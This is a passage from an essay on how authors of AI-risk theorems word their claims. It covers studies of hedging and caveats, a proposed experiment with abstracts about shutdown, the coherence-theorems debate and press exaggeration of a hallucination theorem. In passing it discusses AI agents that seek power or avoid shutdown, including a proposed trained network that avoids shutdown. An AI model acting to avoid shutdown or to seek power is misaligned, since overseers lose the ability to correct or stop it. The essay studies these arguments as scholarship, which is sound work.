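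The survey was too small to rule out that arguments affect experts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. A comparison of two texts would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, although the earlier ratings make the test somewhat more sensitive. The survey also didn't test a theorem. But it gives a realistic idea of how hard these readers are to recruit and how little one short text is likely to change their views.

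### Precise limits and vague doubts

Research on science communication has tested modest wording much more directly, but mostly on the public. Its most useful finding for theorists is that stating a precise limit usually reduces trust less than expressing a vague doubt.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 members of the public. In the first, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the United Kingdom. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

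Across the first four experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the numbers by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people behind them by 0.21. The range lowered trust in the numbers by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the people. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on either kind of trust.

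People who read the verbal statement, which gave no idea of how large the error might be, thought the numbers much more uncertain than people who saw the range did. Similarly, a sentence such as "our results may not apply to real systems" gives readers of a theorem no idea of how limited the result is, while "We prove this for optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments" specifies the cases it covers.

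The comparison is imperfect because the range for unemployment reassured readers that the error was small, whereas a precise scope statement can show machine learning researchers that the theorem covers none of the systems they work on. Such a statement might therefore reduce their trust more than a vague expression of doubt would, and some of that loss would be justified.

The best evidence from scientists comes from Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*. Their participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. They rated findings that the researchers had worded in one of three ways:

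- as a sweeping claim in the present tense, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"
- in the past tense, which ties the finding to the people studied
- with a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests that"

On a five-point scale, participants rated narrower, past-tense claims 0.05 points more credible than sweeping ones, and hedged claims 0.14 points less credible. These averages include 100 sets of answers from two chatbots. Psychologists and biomedical researchers, the experts closest to the subject, favored the past tense slightly more than laypeople did, by a further 0.11 and 0.24 points respectively.

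Participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Among the human participants, 64 percent chose "this study suggests", 16 percent chose the past tense and only 6 percent chose the sweeping claim. Several objected that "might" conveyed almost nothing, and one wrote that such a claim "doesn't need any study at all to say that". A machine learning researcher could make the same complaint about a theorem presented only as an intuition pump, so that is probably the riskiest of the four modest wordings.

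The popularity of "this study suggests" doesn't quite match the low ratings for hedged claims. Peters and colleagues think this is because some of the hedged claims used "might". Either way, "suggests" is the wrong word for a theorem, because a proof establishes its conclusion and "suggests" makes it harder to distinguish what the author has proved from the claim about trained systems.

### Whether caveats make people lose interest

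An author may also fear that readers will stop reading when they reach a caveat. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 758 people recruited online and 29 journalism students. In the first experiment, people read short science stories, some of which ended with a caveat. A general call for more research made the scientists seem 0.90 standard deviations less confident. Adding a specific reason for caution increased the effect to 1.18. Neither caveat had any noticeable effect on how interesting people found the stories.

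The journalism students chose which of 16 press releases deserved a news article. They were about as likely to choose a release with a caveat as one without, although a few gave the caveat as a reason for rejecting a release. Bott and colleagues also tested replacing firm wording such as "reduces" with "may reduce", which made no clear difference either.

In another of their experiments, they wrote sentences that began with words like "one limitation of the research was" but went on to describe something that wasn't a limitation. These sentences still made the scientists seem less confident, by 0.21 standard deviations. Readers apparently respond to the label "limitation" even when no limitation follows. A reader who can't follow the symmetry condition in a power-seeking theorem might likewise become more cautious without learning which environments the theorem covers. Reader caution is therefore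 a poor test of a scope statement, and authors should check whether readers can apply the statement to an example.

These results were about news stories, and the main measure was how confident the *scientists* seemed. An author of a theorem needs to know whether readers believe the result and think it matters. In *how scientists communicate*, DeJesus, Callanan and Gelman describe work closer to the question of whether readers think a result matters. According to UC Santa Cruz (2019), they and a colleague found sweeping claims in 89 percent of the research summaries from nearly 1,150 psychology articles. In their experiments, readers judged findings to be more important when the wording was sweeping. These readers were psychology students and members of the public, not the experts for whom the articles were written.

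In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, Clelland and Haigh repeated the comparison with 101 members of the public and real news headlines. Changing "helps teens" to "helps some teens" lowered ratings of importance from 5.43 to 5.27 on a scale from 0 to 7. The share of people that readers expected to benefit also fell, from 54 to 50 percent. Changing the headline to the past tense did not significantly affect either measure. A drop of 0.16 points is a small loss for a more accurate claim. However, "some" restricts a claim much less than "for optimal policies" does.

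Who states the limits may also matter. According to SciCommBites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, Ratcliff and Wicke found that a news report gained credibility when the study's own scientists disclosed its limitations, but not when outside scientists did. If the same holds for theorem papers, an author who states the missing bridging assumption could gain credibility that they would not gain if a critic pointed it out first.

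### Whether mathematics impresses mathematicians

The case for keeping a theorem prominent assumes that the mathematics itself adds credibility. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested a crude version of this assumption on 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees, recruited through an online job site. Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random, containing an equation that came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in context.

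| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The intervals are calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations. Irrelevant mathematics raised the ratings overall, but there is no sign that it did so among the people whose training is closest to that of machine learning researchers. Eriksson suggests this is because people without mathematical training can't easily judge an equation for themselves, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

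These findings suggest that machine learning researchers won't be impressed by just any theorem, but they don't show how researchers would react to a valid and relevant one, because the equation was neither. Alignment theorems often fall in between, since their mathematics is correct but its relevance is doubtful. Readers who can follow a proof are probably quicker to notice that it is about optimal policies. If so, exaggerating a theorem's relevance would do little to persuade them, and stating its limits would weaken its appeal less than authors fear. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from 69 people with science degrees, most of them probably not researchers, who read about food sharing and prison records.

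### What peer reviews could add

Peer reviews would be more direct evidence, since the reviewers are often machine learning researchers and their opinions decide whether a paper is published. NeurIPS accepted *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which states its limits in several places, so stating limits doesn't always get a theorem paper rejected. But Turner and colleagues had also strengthened their theorems between versions, and one acceptance isn't enough to tell whether the more careful wording helped.

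A researcher could collect reviews of many papers that prove alignment theorems and record whether each reviewer treated a stated limit as a strength, a weakness or neither. ICLR would be a good source because it publishes reviews of rejected papers, while NeurIPS does so only if the authors agree. The comparison would still be rough because careful authors may also prove better theorems. NeurIPS also tells reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, but reviewers who follow that rule might still think less of the result.

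### An experiment with one theorem and several abstracts

A randomized experiment could isolate the effect of the wording. Researchers would invite recent authors from machine learning conferences and show each author one of six abstracts about shutdown. The abstracts would be the same length, omit author names, and differ mainly in how they present the central claim.

| Group | Central claim |
|---|---|
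| Prose only | "An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown." |
| Strong | "We prove that capable AI agents will tend to avoid shutdown." |
| Scope statement | "We prove this for optimal policies. Trained systems may not follow them." |
| Tendency claim | "In environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies avoid shutdown for most reward functions." |
| Intuition pump | "We offer a theorem about optimal policies as a simplified case for thinking about shutdown." |
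| Model organism | "We prove this for optimal policies and train a network that avoids shutdown for the same reason." |

The experiment would then have four steps:

1. Participants rate how credible and important the result is, and whether they would read the paper.
2. They answer a few questions about what the abstract claims, such as whether it covers a network that has not learned the optimal policy.
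3. They give a probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that the informal argument about shutdown is right.
4. They read a short, accurate account of experiments in which trained agents did not learn the optimal policy, and then give the probability again.

Comparing the strong wording with the prose shows whether calling the claim a theorem adds any credibility. Comparing it with each modest wording shows how much persuasiveness is lost by claiming less. The prose group reads the same account in the last step, so the change in its answers shows how much the experiments affect people who never saw a theorem. If the group with the strong wording ends up less persuaded than the prose group, its members have probably treated a problem with the theorem as a problem with the argument.

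With about 175 people per group, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Six groups would require 1,050 people. In Field's survey, about 8 percent of the people invited got past the reading, and at that rate the researchers would need to send about 13,000 invitations. If they compared the strong wording with all four modest ones and corrected for the four comparisons, they would need about 250 people per group.

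A smaller version of the experiment could keep only the prose, the strong wording and the scope statement, with 525 people and about 6,600 invitations. If people also gave the probability before reading the abstract, and their answers before and after correlated at 0.6, about 112 people per group would be enough. But the early question could reveal the purpose of the experiment, and some people might stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

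The researchers should decide in advance how to interpret a result of no difference. With 175 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore rule out a large loss of credibility, such as the 0.55 that van der Bles and colleagues found for vague doubt. It would probably miss a loss as small as the 0.15 they found for ranges, because detecting a loss that small would take about 700 people per group.

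The researchers would need to analyze the model organism group separately, because its abstract offers extra evidence as well as different wording. They should also repeat the experiment with at least one other theorem, such as the one on subliminal learning, since the results for a single theorem might depend on its subject. Afterward, they should tell participants who saw the strong wording that it overstates the theorem.

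## Whether modest claims prevent refutations that reach too far

When an attempt to formalize an argument fails, readers should usually trust the argument somewhat less. Suppose a reader gives an informal argument a 40 percent chance of being right. If it is right, researchers have a one-in-two chance of finding a sound formalization. If it is wrong, they have a one-in-four chance, since a wrong argument may still hold in some simplified model. These numbers are only illustrative. Among 100 such arguments, the results would be:

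| | Sound formalization found | None found |
|---|---|---|
| Argument is right | 20 | 20 |
| Argument is wrong | 15 | 45 |
| Share that are right | 57% | 31% |

A sound formalization raises belief in the argument from 40 to about 57 percent, and a failed one lowers it to about 31 percent. Failure counts against the argument but doesn't refute it. A reader who thought a theorem was sound and then learns otherwise should go from 57 to 31 percent, not just back to 40. But if sound formalizations were rare even for right arguments, a failure would barely lower belief.

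The reader would be justified in lowering their belief to 5 percent only if they thought researchers find a sound formalization for at least 92 percent of correct arguments. Three independent failures would lower belief to about 16 percent. But three theorems that all fail because they assume optimal policies are closer to one failure than to three.

A theorem's scope statement can keep readers from counting an experiment outside that scope as a failure of the theorem, but only if they read the statement and it mentions the limit that people end up arguing about.

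### What writers claimed for coherence theorems

An agent maximizes expected utility if it assigns a number to every outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Writers on AI risk have long cited "coherence theorems" as a reason to expect advanced AI systems to behave this way. Omohundro wrote in *The basic AI drives* that a system's preferences can always take this form unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, described a large family of such theorems and wrote that they all lead to the same conclusion.

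Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. Theorems establish that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
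3. So it will be possible to represent them as maximizing expected utility.

Authors typically add that such systems would seek resources and resist shutdown. Thornley's objection is to the first step. None of the theorems that people cite for it establishes it:

| Theorem | Subject | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms | Dominated strategies play no part in it |
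| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief | They don't constrain preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief | It covers neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | Policies that no other policy dominates | It assumes that preferences are complete and transitive |

Completeness means that, of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In Thornley's counterexample, an agent chooses between its long-lost wedding album and a Fabergé egg. It prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that, whereas an indifferent agent would take the egg and the dollar. No set of numbers fits these preferences, because the egg would need the same number as the album both with and without the dollar, but a higher number with the dollar than without it.

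The usual argument for completeness is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. The agent swaps the egg for the album, then swaps the album for the egg and pays a dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley replies that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it would refuse to pay a dollar to get it back. This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

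### The replies to Thornley

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, called its title "just straightforwardly wrong". The cited theorems are real and concern coherence, so Habryka thought the title was like saying there are no voting impossibility theorems because their assumptions don't always hold. Habryka was also confident that almost nobody on Thornley's list believed that any sufficiently advanced AI must be representable as an expected utility maximizer.

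Thornley replied that the post targeted the weaker claim that every agent that can't be represented this way would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Habryka was right that "coherence theorem" can have a broader meaning, but the first step of the argument still fails.

Yudkowsky offered a counterexample to the title's claim. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each trade and end up where it started. If an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete such a cycle. Yudkowsky concluded that this argument and the complete class theorem together give at least one coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the penny argument rules out only cyclic preferences, which is weaker than requiring transitivity, and that the policy blocks the swaps.

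Yudkowsky later made the stronger point that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money. Suppose the agent has the egg and can trade it for the album, then trade the album for the egg and a dollar. If it refuses the first trade, it misses out on the dollar. Thornley's policy, as worded, allows this refusal. But the agent can avoid the mistake by comparing whole plans and never choosing one whose outcome is worse than another's. It still doesn't have to rank the egg against the album, so Thornley's objection holds with this small change.

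Habryka asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. One reader suggested an AI trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Another proposed a weaker theorem, in which an agent with incomplete preferences acts as if it first picked one of several utility functions at random. Thornley thought the theorem sounded right and pointed to a similar published result.

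### How much depended on the theorems

Thornley considers coherence arguments only "a moderately important part" of the basic case for existential risk from AI. The post concludes that money pumps give little reason to expect advanced AI systems to maximize expected utility. It doesn't conclude that such systems would be safe, so the refutation as written doesn't reach too far.

Some of the writing that Thornley criticizes did qualify its claims. Two of the quoted web pages carried disclaimers, such as "This page's quality has not been assessed", but these don't tell readers which assumption to doubt. In another quoted passage, Katja Grace wrote that agents that don't maximize expected utility will make worse choices by their own standards, "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". Habryka thought this qualification answered the criticism. Thornley replied that it concerns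 a different problem. Grace allows that the situations may never occur, while Thornley denies that they have to exist even in principle. Grace's qualification was true, but it didn't mention completeness, the assumption that mattered here.

Thornley defined "coherence theorems" in the post's second sentence, but several readers still objected to the title, as a commenter had objected to the title of the power-seeking paper. Thornley replied that the full claim was too long for a title. Critics of theorems, like the people who prove them, evidently struggle to get readers to notice the stated limits of their claims.

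### Grace's argument for a "force"

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already given a weaker version of the conclusion. Grace was answering the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had objected that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground might value that exact series of twitches. If Shah is right, learning that an AI maximizes expected utility doesn't rule out any behavior.

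Grace replied that coherence can matter by making some behavior more likely, even if it rules none out. Grace also argued that coherence depends on what an agent actually prefers, not on whether an observer can invent preferences to fit its actions.

For example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 instead of $5 and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted this outcome. If it instead values memberships and money but weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change, its designers have a reason to change it, and more consistent competitors may do better.

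Grace guesses that this pressure usually makes agents more goal-directed, but denies that advanced AI will therefore tend to be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it.

Thornley's objection affects this version much less. An agent that follows Thornley's policy is under no pressure to complete its preferences, but the gym assistant still has a reason to fix its inconsistent ones. A claim about a pressure allows exceptions, so one agent that avoids the pressure doesn't refute the claim. The drawback is that such a claim predicts little until someone measures how strong the pressure is.

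### The hallucination theorem

In the second case, readers exaggerated the theorem itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models often state with confidence. Their main theorem is about base models, which have been through pretraining on a large body of text but not the later training that turns them into chatbots. In its simplest form, it is

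err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous outputs it could give. The term err_IIV comes from an "Is-It-Valid" test, which mixes valid examples from the training data with an equal share of random errors. The test counts an example as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and err_IIV is the share of examples this rule misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's own outputs have a probability above that threshold and how often the training data do.

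Suppose a model must give a stranger's birthday with no information about it, so it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so δ is 0, and the model rejects even the right date and gets half the test wrong. The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7 percent.

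Suppose the model always answers "I don't know", although the training data always give a date. It makes no errors, but the theorem is still true because δ is now 1, which pushes the bound below zero, where it no longer guarantees any errors. A model can therefore avoid all errors by being badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could match its training data better by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can make δ larger.

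They also estimate how many errors to expect. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts corrections from this figure that shrink as the data grow. For a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 percent with a million training examples and about 19 percent with a billion.

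### What the press made of it

Under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know". OpenAI's blog post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, on the grounds that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

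Two weeks later, the trade magazine Computerworld ran the headline "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) repeated Computerworld's claim that better engineering can't solve the problem. FlowingData quoted Computerworld's list of three mathematical factors that "made hallucinations inevitable". IIT Library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university guide for students, cites the paper and states that "we now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable".

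The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* is odder, because the article also explains that models could stop responding when they are unsure. That is why the authors say hallucinations are avoidable. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* did report that view. These examples can't show how common the mistake was, but at least one headline directly contradicts a sentence in OpenAI's announcement.

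Journalists had good reason to write that chatbots still hallucinate. In one test in OpenAI's post, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 percent of questions and got 26 percent wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1 percent and got 75 percent wrong. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about invented species and allowed them to answer "NA". The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5 to 92 percent. Some models clearly can abstain, while others rarely do even when given the option. The theorem covers only base models, so it explains neither result.

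Readers may have missed the scope statement because of where it appears. The clearest version is a heading partway through a technical section. In the abstract, the limit depends on the word "pretrained", and many readers won't know that the chatbots they use have had further training. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), has its condition in the title, but only as the technical word "calibrated". OpenAI's plain denial comes near the end of its post.

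Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) left out the heading about base models in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They write in the abstract that facts without repeated support in the training data "yield unavoidable errors", and only in the next sentence that later training is meant to correct them. Someone who reads only the first of these sentences could easily repeat the Computerworld headline. In the main text, they describe hallucination as a result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

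The exaggeration also makes an overgeneralized refutation more likely. If someone builds a chatbot that never hallucinates, readers of these headlines will think the theorem is wrong. They may also dismiss the paper's informal argument that developers encourage guessing when they grade models only on accuracy. But such a chatbot wouldn't contradict the theorem, and if developers had built it by rewarding it for declining to answer, it would support the argument about grading.

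### Modest wording as a shield

Modest wording can also protect authors who don't deserve it. An author might tell a general audience that a theorem proves AI systems will seek power, then tell a critic that it only covers optimal policies. Critics often call this retreat from a bold claim to a more defensible one a motte-and-bailey argument. Pfleiderer saw a similar problem in chameleon models.

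The belief calculation shows the problem with it. Success raised belief from 40 to 57 percent only because failure would have lowered it to 31. If the author would describe any outcome as consistent with the theorem, every outcome counts as a success whether the argument is right or wrong, so belief should stay at 40.

The coherence debate gives this objection some support. One passage that Thornley quotes states, without mentioning completeness, that agents without consistent utilities "will exhibit qualitatively destructive behavior". In response to criticism, Habryka said that hardly anyone believed the strong claim. In a conversation with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky described the theorems as "mathematical spotlights" on a deeper idea, and complained about people who look up a theorem and question its relevance because its assumptions don't hold. Readers who found the theorems persuasive because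 they were theorems could fairly feel that the argument had changed.

But the strong and weak statements in this debate mostly came from different people. Omohundro made a stronger claim than Habryka, and disagreement within a community is not evidence that any one member is evasive. An author can also honestly believe a strong claim while proving only a weaker one, as Turner and colleagues did. This is fine as long as readers can tell what was proved from what is expected. Turner later changed his mind in public, which is different from retreating only when a critic appears.

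To test whether an author keeps to a theorem's stated scope, a reviewer can check whether the author's talks, interviews, blog posts or policy advice ever use the theorem to support a claim outside that scope without the bridging assumption.

Kalai and colleagues mostly keep their claims within what their result shows. The first point in Vempala's 2025 talk, which shares the paper's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is that "pre-training provably encourages hallucinations", which limits the claim to pre-training. Their least careful statement is the *Nature* abstract. Grace is also careful, claiming only a force toward goal-directed behavior in the post's title and denying in its conclusion that AI will therefore be goal-directed. Omohundro's sentence about vulnerabilities overreaches because it presents the conclusion as a theorem and omits the completeness assumption. Some of LawZero's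 publicity also overreaches because it omits the conditions stated in its paper.

The test has limits. It needs several statements by the same people, and it shouldn't blame researchers for headlines they didn't write.

### When a critic may reject the whole argument

Sometimes a critic is right to reject more than the theorem. If an author argues that AI systems will be dangerous *because* a theorem establishes that they will maximize expected utility, and no such theorem exists, the argument fails, and the critic doesn't have to prove that AI systems will be safe. Thorstad's critique is also fair when applied to people who infer a threat to humanity from the power-seeking theorems alone.

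The critic still has to check which other arguments used the same premise. Russell's coffee-fetching machine doesn't depend on coherence theorems, because Russell simply gave it a reward function. Tarsney's results are more exposed. Tarsney assumes agents that maximize expected utility, so the results remain true, but Thornley's objection makes it less certain that they apply to advanced AI systems. A critic could keep these consequences separate by writing:

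No theorem establishes that agents avoid dominated strategies only if they maximize expected utility, so arguments that rely on this premise fail. Results that assume agents maximize expected utility are still true, but there must be another reason to apply them to advanced AI. Arguments that do not use the premise are unaffected.
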